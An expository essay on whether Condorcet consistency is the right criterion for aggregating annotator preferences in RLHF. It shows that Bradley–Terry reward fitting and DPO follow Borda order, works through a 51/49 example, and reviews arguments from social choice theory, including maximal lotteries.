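# Is Condorcet consistency the right criterion for aggregating annotator preferences in AI training?

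## How annotators' comparisons become one choice

In training large language models, preference aggregation is the step that turns many people's judgments about a model's responses into a single training objective. Developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the kind that annotators prefer. How developers combine the answers matters mainly when annotators disagree, because the method then determines whose judgment prevails. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how individual preferences can be combined into a collective decision, have long compared such methods. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply their results to language models.

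In eighteenth-century France, the Marquis de Condorcet argued that an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote should win. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed scoring each option by its position in every voter's ranking and picking the one with the highest total. The two rules often pick the same option, but not always. In its idealized form, the standard way of training language models on human comparisons follows Borda's rule, so a developer who wants the Condorcet winner whenever one exists has to change the method.

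### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual pipeline starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). For a prompt x, the developer typically samples two or more responses from a model, and an annotator picks the better one by a stated criterion, such as helpfulness. Some projects ask for a ranking of several responses and then break it into pairs. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers have found annotators through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and similar services, and have given much less thought to whom these people represent.

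The next stage receives a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response an annotator preferred (y⁺), and the response the annotator passed over (y⁻). The triples don't include the annotator's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", which can also include the criterion an annotator used. For instance, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a model trained on the combined data cannot determine which criterion lay behind each label.

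The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The standard statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Fitting means choosing r to make the observed labels as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, a sum over all the triples:

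L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, and the push weakens as the preferred response's lead grows. When two annotators disagree about the same pair, their labels push the scores in opposite directions, and the fitted gap between the scores is a compromise.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the language model itself. The developer generates responses with the model, scores them with the reward model, and updates the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A KL penalty keeps the result close to the model that the process started from. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training, each of which assigns probabilities to responses. RLHF then looks for the π that maximizes, on average over prompts,

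Training chooses the policy π that maximizes E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π₀ ), where y is sampled from π and KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The KL term is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and τ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. If training could reach the exact optimum, π(y|x) would be proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ ). Training would thus multiply each response's starting probability by a factor that rises with its reward. When τ is small, the factor rises steeply, and a response with a slightly higher reward can receive nearly all the probability. A choice about aggregation that looks minor when the developer fits the reward model can therefore have a very visible effect on the finished product.

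Human comparisons no longer enter every part of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, holds that preference tuning shapes taste well and correctness poorly, and reports that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work in which a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can check the response to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning stage, so the team never trained a separate reward model. Other teams keep the RLHF stage but collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its rewards from an existing open reward model, so the aggregation happened earlier, in another team's training run. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that many new teams substitute AI feedback because human data is expensive and hard to collect well. Human comparisons, whether new or inherited,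 therefore matter most where no program can mark an answer right or wrong, such as on tone, style, what to include and how to handle a contested subject. On these matters, a disagreement between annotators is also least likely to be a mistake by one of them.

### Win rates and the criteria built on them

For a fixed prompt and a finite set of candidate responses, the win rate P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′. It is a property of the annotator population, and its definition does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes that population correctly.

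A Condorcet winner is a response whose win rate against every other candidate is above one half. Condorcet consistency requires an aggregation rule to select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. For a trained model, "select" can mean either that the response gets the highest reward or that the model gives it nearly all the probability as the KL penalty shrinks.

A response that more than half of the annotators rank first is always a Condorcet winner, because the same majority prefers it in every head-to-head contest. But a Condorcet winner need not be the majority's first choice, because a different majority can support it in each contest. Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators rank X over Y over Z, 35 rank Z over Y over X, and 25 rank Y over X over Z. Then Y beats X by 60 to 40 and Z by 65 to 35, so Y is the Condorcet winner, although fewer annotators rank it first than rank either X or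 Z first.

Published definitions do not always clearly distinguish a Condorcet winner from a majority's favourite. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) list the majority requirement separately, but they describe a Condorcet winner as an alternative that is better than all others "for the majority of voters", which a reader could take to mean one fixed majority with one favourite. Their adaptation of Condorcet consistency to reward models departs further from the classical idea. It compares the mean difference in reward across the population rather than the number of people who prefer each alternative, so a minority with intense preferences can outweigh a majority with mild ones.

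A Condorcet winner may not exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which majorities form a Condorcet cycle, with A beating B by 12 to 11, B beating C by 13 to 10, and C beating A by 15 to 8. Three well-known voting rules, including Borda's, each produce a different winner in this example. Condorcet consistency doesn't determine which option should win in such cases.

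The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against a response drawn from the candidate distribution D, the distribution from which the developer draws the responses that annotators see, with a response tied against itself:

Borda(y) = E[ P(y ≻ z) ], where z comes from D and P(y ≻ y) = ½.

Because the formula includes D, a response's score depends on which other responses the developer sampled and how often. If every response is equally likely to be sampled and annotators have strict rankings, the definition gives the same order as the familiar points count, in which a voter's ranking of three options gives 0 points to the last, 1 to the middle and 2 to the top. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives the arithmetic connecting these points to head-to-head margins.

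The average welfare of a response y is the mean of uᵢ(y), its utility to annotator i, over all annotators. Utilitarian aggregation selects the response with the highest average welfare. Win rates and Borda scores use only which response each annotator prefers, but average welfare also depends on how much better the annotator finds it, which a comparison alone doesn't record.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

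Bradley and Terry's model assumes that every response has a true quality, that annotators perceive it with some noise, and that enough labels will average the noise away. When annotators really disagree, there is no single quality to measure, yet the fitting procedure still returns one score per response. The fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores if the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both members of each pair independently from D, and lets every response have its own score, unconstrained by a neural network. The proof below follows a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

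With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss for one prompt becomes an average over pairs:

L(r) = − E[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ], where y and z come independently from D.

Take the derivative with respect to the score r(y) of one particular response. That response enters the average both as the winner and as the loser of a comparison. Using the identity 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), the two contributions combine into

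∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ].

At a minimum this derivative is zero. Since D(y) is positive for any response that annotators can see, the first-order condition becomes

E[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] = E[ P(y ≻ z) ] = Borda(y).

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is y's actual average win rate. Fitting therefore makes the predicted average correct for each response, but it does not guarantee that the prediction for an individual pair is correct.

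Let f(t) = E[ σ( t − r(z) ) ] be the average win rate that the fitted model would predict for a response with score t. f is strictly increasing because σ is. The first-order condition gives Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every response y, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted reward.

The argument holds even if the annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If each annotator is perfectly consistent but they disagree with one another, the rewards will still follow the Borda order.

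According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation between predicted and actual averages appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on how to score tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the model is true of the data. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption and gives the version closest to the one above. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF and read it as a statement about whose preferences prevail. They also point to related work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014.

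The proof requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite rewards, which it may not do. If every annotator prefers one response to all others, for example, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. When all pairs are compared equally often, the penalty adds to f a term that also increases with the reward, so the ranking doesn't change.

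Other conditions matter more in practice. One is that every pair appears equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the equivalence for that case and warns that it may fail when some pairs appear more often than others. Another is that the reward is unrestricted. Real reward models are neural networks that score all responses to all prompts with the same parameters, so the score of one response constrains the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that when the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even if every annotator prefers the second. The Borda theorem rules that out for unrestricted rewards. It is therefore best read as a description of what the training objective favours when these conditions hold. A deployed reward model may depart from Borda,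 but there is no reason to expect that its departures lead to the Condorcet winner.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that DPO uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective. The best model multiplies the starting probabilities by a factor proportional to exp( r(x, y) / τ ), so r(x, y) equals τ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and minimizes over π directly. In the idealized setting, with the same data and no restriction on π, this is the same minimization as fitting the reward model, written in different variables. The ratio of each response's trained probability to its starting probability therefore follows the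 order of the Borda scores, as the reward does.

Only the order of the Borda scores carries over to DPO. *Aggregation*, a chapter of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, states that DPO raises probabilities in proportion to Borda scores. This is stronger than the chapter's derivation supports, because the size of the increase also depends on τ. *Aggregation* also states that the link to a clean voting rule no longer holds when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the annotators. That warning is too strong for the ranking, as the next example illustrates.

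### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose 100 annotators judge three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. Fifty-one annotators rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. Each annotator labels every pair according to their own ranking, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, with the same people on each side, and B beats C by 100 to 0. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, and here it is also the majority's first choice. B wins the points count with 149 points (one from each of the 51 and two from each of the 49), against 102 for A (two from each of the 51) and 49 for C. The table shows the win rates, each response's average win rate against the other two, and the rewards that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. A's reward can be set at zero because only differences between rewards affect the loss.

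| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

The averages leave out each response's tie with itself. If D is uniform over the three responses, counting that tie would change the averages to about 0.51, 0.66 and 0.33 without changing their order.

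The fit gives B the highest reward by a clear margin, although a narrow majority prefers A to B. No set of three rewards can reproduce these win rates under the Bradley–Terry model. To match A's 51 percent win rate against both B and C, B and C would need the same reward, just below A's. The model would then predict an even split between B and C, but the annotators unanimously prefer B. With the rewards in the table, which minimize the loss, the model predicts that A beats B 33 percent of the time (the true figure is 51), that A beats C 69 percent of the time (again 51), and that B beats C 82 percent of the time (100). For each response, one predicted win rate is 18 percentage points too high and the other 18 too low, so its average predicted win rate equals its actual average, as the first-order condition requires.

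The reversal carries over to the language model. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. With τ = 1, exact optimization of the RLHF objective would raise B to about 58 percent and lower A to 29 and C to 13. With τ = 0.1, B would get more than 99.9 percent. (If the starting model already strongly favoured A, a heavy KL penalty could leave A the most likely response, but training would still have shifted probability from A toward B.) The τ = 1 figures also show why "in proportion to Borda scores" is too strong, because training multiplies B's probability by about twice the factor it applies to A's, while B's average win rate is only about one and a half times A's.

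Training selects B even though the annotators answered consistently, the data are complete, and the optimizer found the true minimum. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-learning objectives can implement a particular voting rule even when their designers intend to stay neutral about how to aggregate. The 51/49 example is a simple case of this. A developer could instead get A by using a training method that selects Condorcet winners, so either choice needs a defence.

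Social choice theorists have long argued over such profiles. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* takes the majoritarian side against the mathematician Donald Saari, whom it credits with arguably the most vigorous and systematic defence of Borda so far. In the 51/49 example, the case for A is that a majority prefers it to B and to C, and that B overtakes it in the Borda count only because of B's record against C, a response that every annotator ranks below B and nobody would propose to select. The case for B is that all 100 annotators rank it first or second, while 49 rank A last, and that a lead of two annotators in a hundred is a weak reason to give nearly half of them the response they like least. Utilitarians would not choose either response without knowing how much the 51 gain from A over B and how much the 49 lose, which the comparisons don't show.

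## The arguments for selecting the Condorcet winner

There are three arguments for selecting A in the 51/49 example. The first extends majority rule from two options to many. The second is that a choice between A and B should not depend on C. The third is that a majority would want to replace any other selection. Each argument starts with a claim that is hard to dispute for two responses and applies it to three or more, and most of the disagreement is about whether that extension is justified.

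### Extending majority rule beyond two options

Majority rule has an unusually strong justification when there are only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible set of votes. It must treat all voters alike, and it must treat both options alike. If an option is winning or tied and one voter changes their mind in its favour, that option must win.

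The proof is short. If the rule treats all voters alike, only the number of votes on each side can matter, and if it also treats both options alike, equal numbers must produce a tie. Suppose 49 annotators prefer A, 49 prefer B and two abstain, which is a tie. If one abstainer then votes for A, A must win, and if the other does the same, A must still win. A vote of 51 to 49 therefore selects A, and the same steps work for any margin.

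A developer might reject some of these conditions. A doctor's label on a medical answer may deserve more weight than a layperson's, and a developer may want the cautious answer to win unless there is a clear case against it. But when choosing between two responses, a developer who counts all annotators equally and treats both options alike must accept majority rule.

The argument for selecting the Condorcet winner also depends on treating a choice among many responses as a set of choices between pairs, in each of which the majority should prevail. If one response wins all its pairs, selecting a different one overrules the majority that prefers the winner. In the 51/49 example, selecting B overrules the 51 annotators who prefer A.

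May's theorem does not support these extra steps, because it covers only two options. With two responses, Borda's rule also meets all four conditions, since the response that wins the head-to-head vote has the higher average win rate. So does plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places. The theorem therefore does not establish which of these rules is the right way to extend majority rule to more than two options.

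In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, the philosopher Mathias Risse accepts that the extension needs its own argument and tries to supply one. He proposes the Condorcet Proposal (also known as Kemeny's rule), which picks the ranking of the options that matches the most pairwise judgments by voters. Risse then shows that familiar arguments for majority rule carry over to it. One is that majority rule lets the largest possible number of people get their way. With more than two options, the Condorcet Proposal satisfies the largest possible number of individual judgments. In the 51/49 example, the annotators make three judgments each, 300 in total. The ranking A, B, C matches 202 of them. B, A, C, the best ranking with B on top, matches 200.

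A defender of Borda can make the same argument with a different count. Borda points also count individual judgments, and B has 149 to A's 102, so selecting B maximizes the number of judgments in favour of the selected response. Risse concedes this. He thinks that any reasonable procedure maximizes something of interest, and that neither side can refute the other by pointing to what its own procedure maximizes.

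Prasad's *Resolving Majority Rule's Irrationality* offers another extension. It reads majority rule as the consent of a majority rather than its preference, and generalizes May's theorem and three other standard arguments through approval voting, in which each voter marks every option they find acceptable. Prasad concludes that majority rule has several defensible readings, including Borda's. On the approval reading, the rankings alone can't decide the 51/49 example. If all 100 annotators find B acceptable and only the 51 find A acceptable, B wins by 100 to 51. If the 51 instead approve only of A, A wins by 51 to 49.

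### Keeping C out of the choice between A and B

The independence argument starts from the claim that whether A or B is the better selection should depend only on how annotators compare A with B. Those comparisons favour A. The comparisons of A with C also favour A, so by the same reasoning A is a better selection than C. The rule should therefore select A, however annotators compare B with C. This argument avoids the question of how to extend majority rule. Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice made a version of its starting claim famous as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

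*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) uses a small example to argue for independence in language model training. Five people choose between red and blue, and blue wins by three to two. When green is added as a third option, the two who prefer red rank red over green over blue, and the three who prefer blue rank blue over red over green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, and nobody ranks green first, but the Borda scores are now 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Adding green would therefore switch the choice of standard RLHF from blue to red. The 51/49 example has the same structure, with C in the place of green.

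However, no rule that follows the majority when choosing between two options can always satisfy independence. Take a Condorcet cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and suppose that the rule selects A. If B becomes unavailable, the rule must select C, because the majority prefers C to A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C. The same problem arises if the rule first selects B or C. Arrow's impossibility theorem generalizes the problem, and Risse acknowledges that the Condorcet Proposal violates Arrow's condition.

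If a set of responses has a Condorcet winner, that response is also the Condorcet winner of every smaller set that contains it, because it still wins all the remaining contests. Developers who use a Condorcet-consistent rule can then drop any of the losing responses without changing the selection, which is not guaranteed with Borda's rule. This guarantee is an advantage for developers who have little reason to include one losing response rather than another.

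The premise that C is irrelevant is also doubtful. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, described Borda's rule as a rough way to measure how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, by counting the options that the voter places between them. On this view, adding options can change the result because it improves the measurement. In the 51/49 example, the 51 place B directly below A, whereas the 49 place A below a response that every annotator considers worse than B. This may be evidence that the 49 have a stronger preference between A and B.

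The strength of this evidence depends on what C is. If C is a rude or useless answer, ranking A below it expresses a strong objection to A. If C is a slightly clumsier version of B, the 49 may find all three responses acceptable. The rankings are identical in both cases. A rule that satisfies independence ignores the evidence from C even when it is informative, whereas Borda's rule always counts it. Dummett knew that counting uninformative evidence was a problem for Borda's rule. People can also add options deliberately to change a Borda result, and he proposed ways to limit such manipulation.

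### The majority that would replace any other selection

According to the stability argument, a selection is defective if a majority would replace it with a specific alternative. If the developer selects B, 51 of the 100 annotators would rather have A, whereas no majority would agree on a replacement for A. Only the Condorcet winner is free of this defect, so on this view a rule should select it.

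Ingham (2013) tests a closely related idea, the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that a government responding equally to its citizens should not continue a policy when more people would rather replace it than keep it. When majorities form a cycle, every policy fails this test, so the government could choose none of them. Ingham adds that with at least as many options as people, all but one person can prefer the same alternative to whatever the government chooses. For example, suppose 100 annotators rank 100 responses. The first ranks them from 1 to 100, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Then 99 annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, 99 prefer response 2 to response 3, and so on, up to the 99 who prefer response 100 to response 1.

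A majority's wish to replace a selection therefore cannot always disqualify it. A defender of Condorcet can reply that a rule should avoid such objections when possible, as Condorcet consistency requires. But if some majority objections are tolerable, the number of people who object is not the only thing that matters. In the 51/49 example, selecting A gives 49 annotators the response they like least, while selecting B gives 51 their second choice. The stability argument is incomplete without a reason to consider only which group is larger.

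A legislature has a practical reason to select the Condorcet winner, because a majority that dislikes the result can usually pass an amendment. Annotators work separately, usually never learn what the developer selected, and cannot reopen the decision. The nearest equivalent for them is a head-to-head test between two versions of a model. If the same population compared a model that answers A with a model that answers B, the first would win by 51 to 49, and no rival model would beat it on this prompt. A developer who expects to face such tests therefore has a practical reason to want the Condorcet winner, although this reason concerns winning comparisons rather than what annotators are owed.

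### Condorcet's example and Saari's objection

Condorcet supported his criterion with an example in 1785. According to Barnett's *The French Connection*, he described an election with 81 voters in which the method of points goes wrong, and he attributed that method to an unnamed "celebrated Geometer", who was plainly Borda. Thirty voters rank A over B over C, or ABC for short. One votes ACB, 29 vote BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and one CBA.

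A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins under Borda, with 109 points to 101 for A and 33 for C. B also scores higher than A under any other point values that make a first place worth more than a second, because both come last on 11 ballots, but B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places.

Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, drew the opposite conclusion from the example, that the Condorcet winner is the suspect choice. He considers groups of three ballots such as ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each candidate comes first once, second once and last once. Saari argues that these ballots cancel out and should leave the result unchanged. Under Borda's rule they do, because each candidate gets three points. But they change the head-to-head margins, because they favour A over B,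 B over C and C over A by two to one.

Condorcet's profile contains ten copies of this cyclic block and one copy of the reverse block (ACB, CBA and BAC). The table separates these blocks from the other ballots.

| Ballots | Voters | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten blocks of ABC, BCA, CAB | 30 | 20–10 | 20–10 | 10–20 |
| One block of ACB, CBA, BAC | 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–1 |
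| Remaining ballots: 20 ABC, 28 BAC | 48 | 20–28 | 48–0 | 48–0 |
| Whole profile | 81 | 41–40 | 69–12 | 60–21 |

Without the blocks, 48 voters remain. All of them rank C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. B would then be the Condorcet winner. A's one-vote win over B in the full profile comes entirely from the 33 voters in the blocks, who favour A over B by 21 to 12.

The 51/49 example contains no complete block to delete, since its annotators submit only two different rankings. Saari's reasoning still applies, because if deleting a balanced block should make no difference, neither should adding one. Adding nine annotators, three each with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, puts every response in every position three more times. Each response gains nine Borda points, so B keeps its lead of 47. But B, which had lost to A by 51 to 49, now beats A by 55 to 54 and C by 103 to 6, which makes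 B the Condorcet winner. Saari proves that, with three options, cyclic components of this kind account for every disagreement between Borda's rule and head-to-head majorities.

### Risse's defence

Risse denies that the blocks are neutral. Saari motivates cancelling ballots with a two-candidate election in which 45 people support Sally and 40 support Bill. If we pair each Bill supporter with a Sally supporter and remove the 40 pairs, the five remaining voters decide for Sally. Each removal takes one vote from each side. Removing two opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, also takes one vote from each side of every pairwise contest, and Risse accepts that this should leave the result unchanged. But removing ABC, BCA and CAB removes two votes for A over B and only one for B over A. Anyone who cares about pairwise judgments will see this as deleting evidence for A over B.

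Saari calls the blocks neutral because they give no candidate an advantage over any other. Risse replies that this concerns fairness to candidates and does not show that removing the voters leaves the will of the electorate intact. To show that, Saari would have to assume that aggregation is meant to measure each candidate's standing across the rankings, as Borda's rule does. Someone who wants to know which ranking the pairwise judgments support will reject that assumption. Risse concludes that there is no neutral way to decide which ballots cancel, and that Borda's and Condorcet's rules are both reasonable; he does not claim that Condorcet's is better. Risse (2003), in *Democracy and Social Choice*, had already defended this "multiplicity thesis" against Saari.

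Saari and Risse also disagree about sensitivity to small changes. Saari objects that when 17,000 voters support two rankings equally under the Condorcet Proposal, one more voter can decide between them and send a candidate from the top to the bottom. Risse answers that any majority decision can depend on one vote, and that we shouldn't reject a rule over an odd-looking result without examining the arguments for the rule. The second point weakens Saari's use of Condorcet's profile as much as it weakens attempts to refute Borda's rule with an example such as 51 against 49.

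Another of Saari's arguments bears more directly on annotation data. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same head-to-head tallies as a different group: one voter with ABC, one with CBA, and a confused voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The first two voters in the second group cancel out, leaving only the confused one. Because head-to-head tallies can't distinguish the groups, Saari argues that majority voting treats consistent voters as if some of them were irrational. Risse agrees that this discredits a simple chain of majority votes, but he thinks it fails against the Condorcet Proposal, because both sides are discussing voters who have rankings. He adds that Borda's rule is undefined for voters without rankings, and that in practice one can ask voters for them.

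In *Which is better*, Saari (2006) corrects the claim that Borda's rule is undefined for voters with cyclic preferences. The rule needs only head-to-head tallies, and it treats such a voter's preferences as a tie. Saari is clearly right about model training, because the fitted rewards follow the Borda order even though no one submits a ranking. Risse's practical remedy is also often unavailable, because a developer who bought pairwise labels can't reconstruct the rankings behind them.

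But Borda scores and Condorcet winners depend on the same win rates, so neither rule can distinguish three consistent annotators who disagree from a group that includes a confused one. The rules differ only in that Borda's cancels a cyclic pattern, while a Condorcet-consistent rule lets it influence the selection.

*Which is better* also argues that Risse's word "reasonable" lacks substance. A developer may agree, since training has to follow one rule or the other. Risse's analysis does at least identify what the developer has to decide. If the aim is a response that wins every head-to-head comparison, cyclic blocks are evidence and A is the right selection. If the aim is a response with a high standing across the whole set of candidates, cyclic blocks are noise and B is the right selection.

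### When batches of annotations agree and the pool does not

Social choice theorists usually treat the Condorcet criterion as one desirable property among several. *Applied Social Choice*, for example, describes a table rating voting rules on nine criteria, including two that conflict with the Condorcet criterion. One of the two is reinforcement, also called consistency, which says that if two separate groups of voters select the same option, the combined group should too.

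Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement because an option with the most points in each of two groups of voters also has the most points in total. In the 1970s, Peyton Young proved that among rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, essentially only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. No scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent when there are three or more options.

The nine annotators added to the 51/49 example show why the two properties conflict. On their own, the nine form a symmetrical cycle, so a rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike must declare a three-way tie. The original 100 select A. Under reinforcement, the combined group should also select A, because A wins in the first group and ties for first in the second. But B is the Condorcet winner of the combined group, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must select B.

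The reversal can also occur when each batch has a single, clear selection. The minimax rule selects the response whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest. It is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner has no defeats. Suppose the 100 annotators are one batch and a second batch has 13 annotators. Five of the 13 rank A over C over B, four rank C over B over A, and four rank B over A over C. In this second batch, A loses to B by 8 to 5, B loses to C by 9 to 4, and C loses to A by 9 to 4. A's defeat is the narrowest, so the rule selects A, as it does in the first batch. In the pooled data, B beats A by 57 to 56 and C by 104 to 9, so the rule selects B.

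Developers routinely collect annotations in batches from different vendors, countries or months. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, a response can win in every batch and still lose when the batches are pooled. A defender of the rule can reply that this is not a flaw. In the second batch, a clear majority preferred B to A, and the rule selected A only because the majorities formed a cycle and it had to override one of them. Pooling the data removes the cycle, so the rule no longer has to override the majority for B.

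Such reversals are also limited to cases where at least one batch has no Condorcet winner. If A is the Condorcet winner in both batches, it remains the Condorcet winner in the pool, since two majorities for A over any given response add up to a larger one. Borda's guarantee holds only if both batches compare the same responses in the same proportions, because otherwise the scores don't add up in this way. If one vendor's batch contains many more comparisons with C than another's, pooled Borda scores can be misleading too.

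### When more annotators get a worse result

The no-show paradox occurs when voters get a result they like less by voting than by abstaining. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always selects a single option can produce the paradox. With three options, some Condorcet-consistent rules avoid it.

Minimax selects the response whose worst pairwise defeat is the narrowest. Suppose seven annotators judge four responses, W, X, Y and Z. Three rank them WYXZ, two YXZW, and two XZWY. There is no Condorcet winner, because every response loses to at least one other. W's worst defeats are by 4 to 3, against X and Z. X's worst is by 5 to 2 against Y, Y's is by 5 to 2 against W, and Z's is by 7 to 0 against X. Minimax therefore selects W.

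Two more annotators join, and both rank the responses ZWXY. Z's win over W grows to 6 to 3. Y's win over X shrinks to 5 to 4, and X's only other defeat is by 5 to 4 against W. X now has the narrowest worst defeat, so the rule selects it. Both newcomers prefer W to X, and the rule would have selected W without them. By honestly ranking Z over W and X over Y, they widened W's defeat by Z and narrowed X's defeat by Y.

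This can't happen under Borda's rule. An annotator who prefers W to X gives W more points than X, so adding that annotator can't change the winner from W to X.

Paid annotators have little reason to abstain strategically, which is the usual worry in elections, because they rarely know how their labels will affect the model. The developer faces a more serious problem. Suppose the two newcomers belong to a group that was missing from the data, such as speakers of a particular language, and the developer recruited them to make the model serve this group better. Their labels are accurate and the group is better represented, but the model now gives an answer the group likes less. A developer who looked only at the final selection might easily conclude that the group preferred X.

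### How far maximal lotteries escape

Both drawbacks look different if the rule may select a probability distribution over responses. A language model can easily implement such a distribution because it samples its answers. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability.

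Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic form of reinforcement: if two groups of voters produce the same distribution p over the alternatives, the combined group produces it as well. This holds because the combined group's majority margins are the sum of the two groups' margins. If no other distribution beats p on average in either group, none can in the combined group.

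This guarantee covers only groups whose entire distributions match. In the batch example, the 100 annotators produce A with certainty. The 13 produce A and B with a probability of 38 percent each and C with 23 percent. The pool produces B with certainty. Probabilistic reinforcement holds because the two batches have different distributions, but the developer still sees A disappear from the pooled result, even though no other response was more probable than A in either batch.

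Maximal lotteries do better on participation. Before the two newcomers arrive, the maximal lottery gives W and X a 43 percent chance each and Y 14 percent. Afterwards it gives W 56 percent, X 33 percent and Z 11 percent. The newcomers rank Z first, W second and Y last. The chance of getting Z or W has risen from 43 to 67 percent and the chance of getting Y has fallen to zero, so they gain from taking part however strongly they prefer one option to another.

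Brandl, Brandt and Josef Hofbauer later proved that joining never makes an annotator worse off if annotators compare two distributions by which is more likely to give them the response they prefer. This comparison doesn't account for how much better one response is than another, so annotators with very uneven preferences can still lose expected utility.

The 2016 theorem also supports Condorcet consistency, without assuming that a majority should prevail. Given some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both probabilistic reinforcement and a requirement on how the rule treats groups of near-identical options. Anyone who accepts these two properties, and doesn't mind that a model may randomize, has to select A in the 51/49 example. But a supporter of B has good reason to question whether the two properties deserve more trust than the verdict they lead to.

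### How alignment papers justify the criterion

Much of the alignment literature assumes that Condorcet consistency is desirable. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it "a natural requirement" that a model output the Condorcet winner when there is one, and work out which training objectives achieve this. They note that the concept is dominant in voting theory, but do not argue that language models should satisfy it. The vocabulary of voting theory encourages the assumption. Felsenthal (2010), in a catalogue of voting paradoxes, lists the failure to elect a Condorcet winner as the "Condorcet Winner paradox", which implies that the failure needs explaining.

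In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates "seemingly essential" properties such as Condorcet consistency. One possible answer is that a model can be useful without this property. They instead argue that RLHF does satisfy the criterion under the conditions in which developers usually collect labels. They also write that a desirable rule should meet at least one of three majority requirements, but give no supporting argument. They do not consider the classical criteria sufficient, however. A language model produces a distribution over responses, so they propose additional criteria for how that distribution should reflect annotators' preferences.

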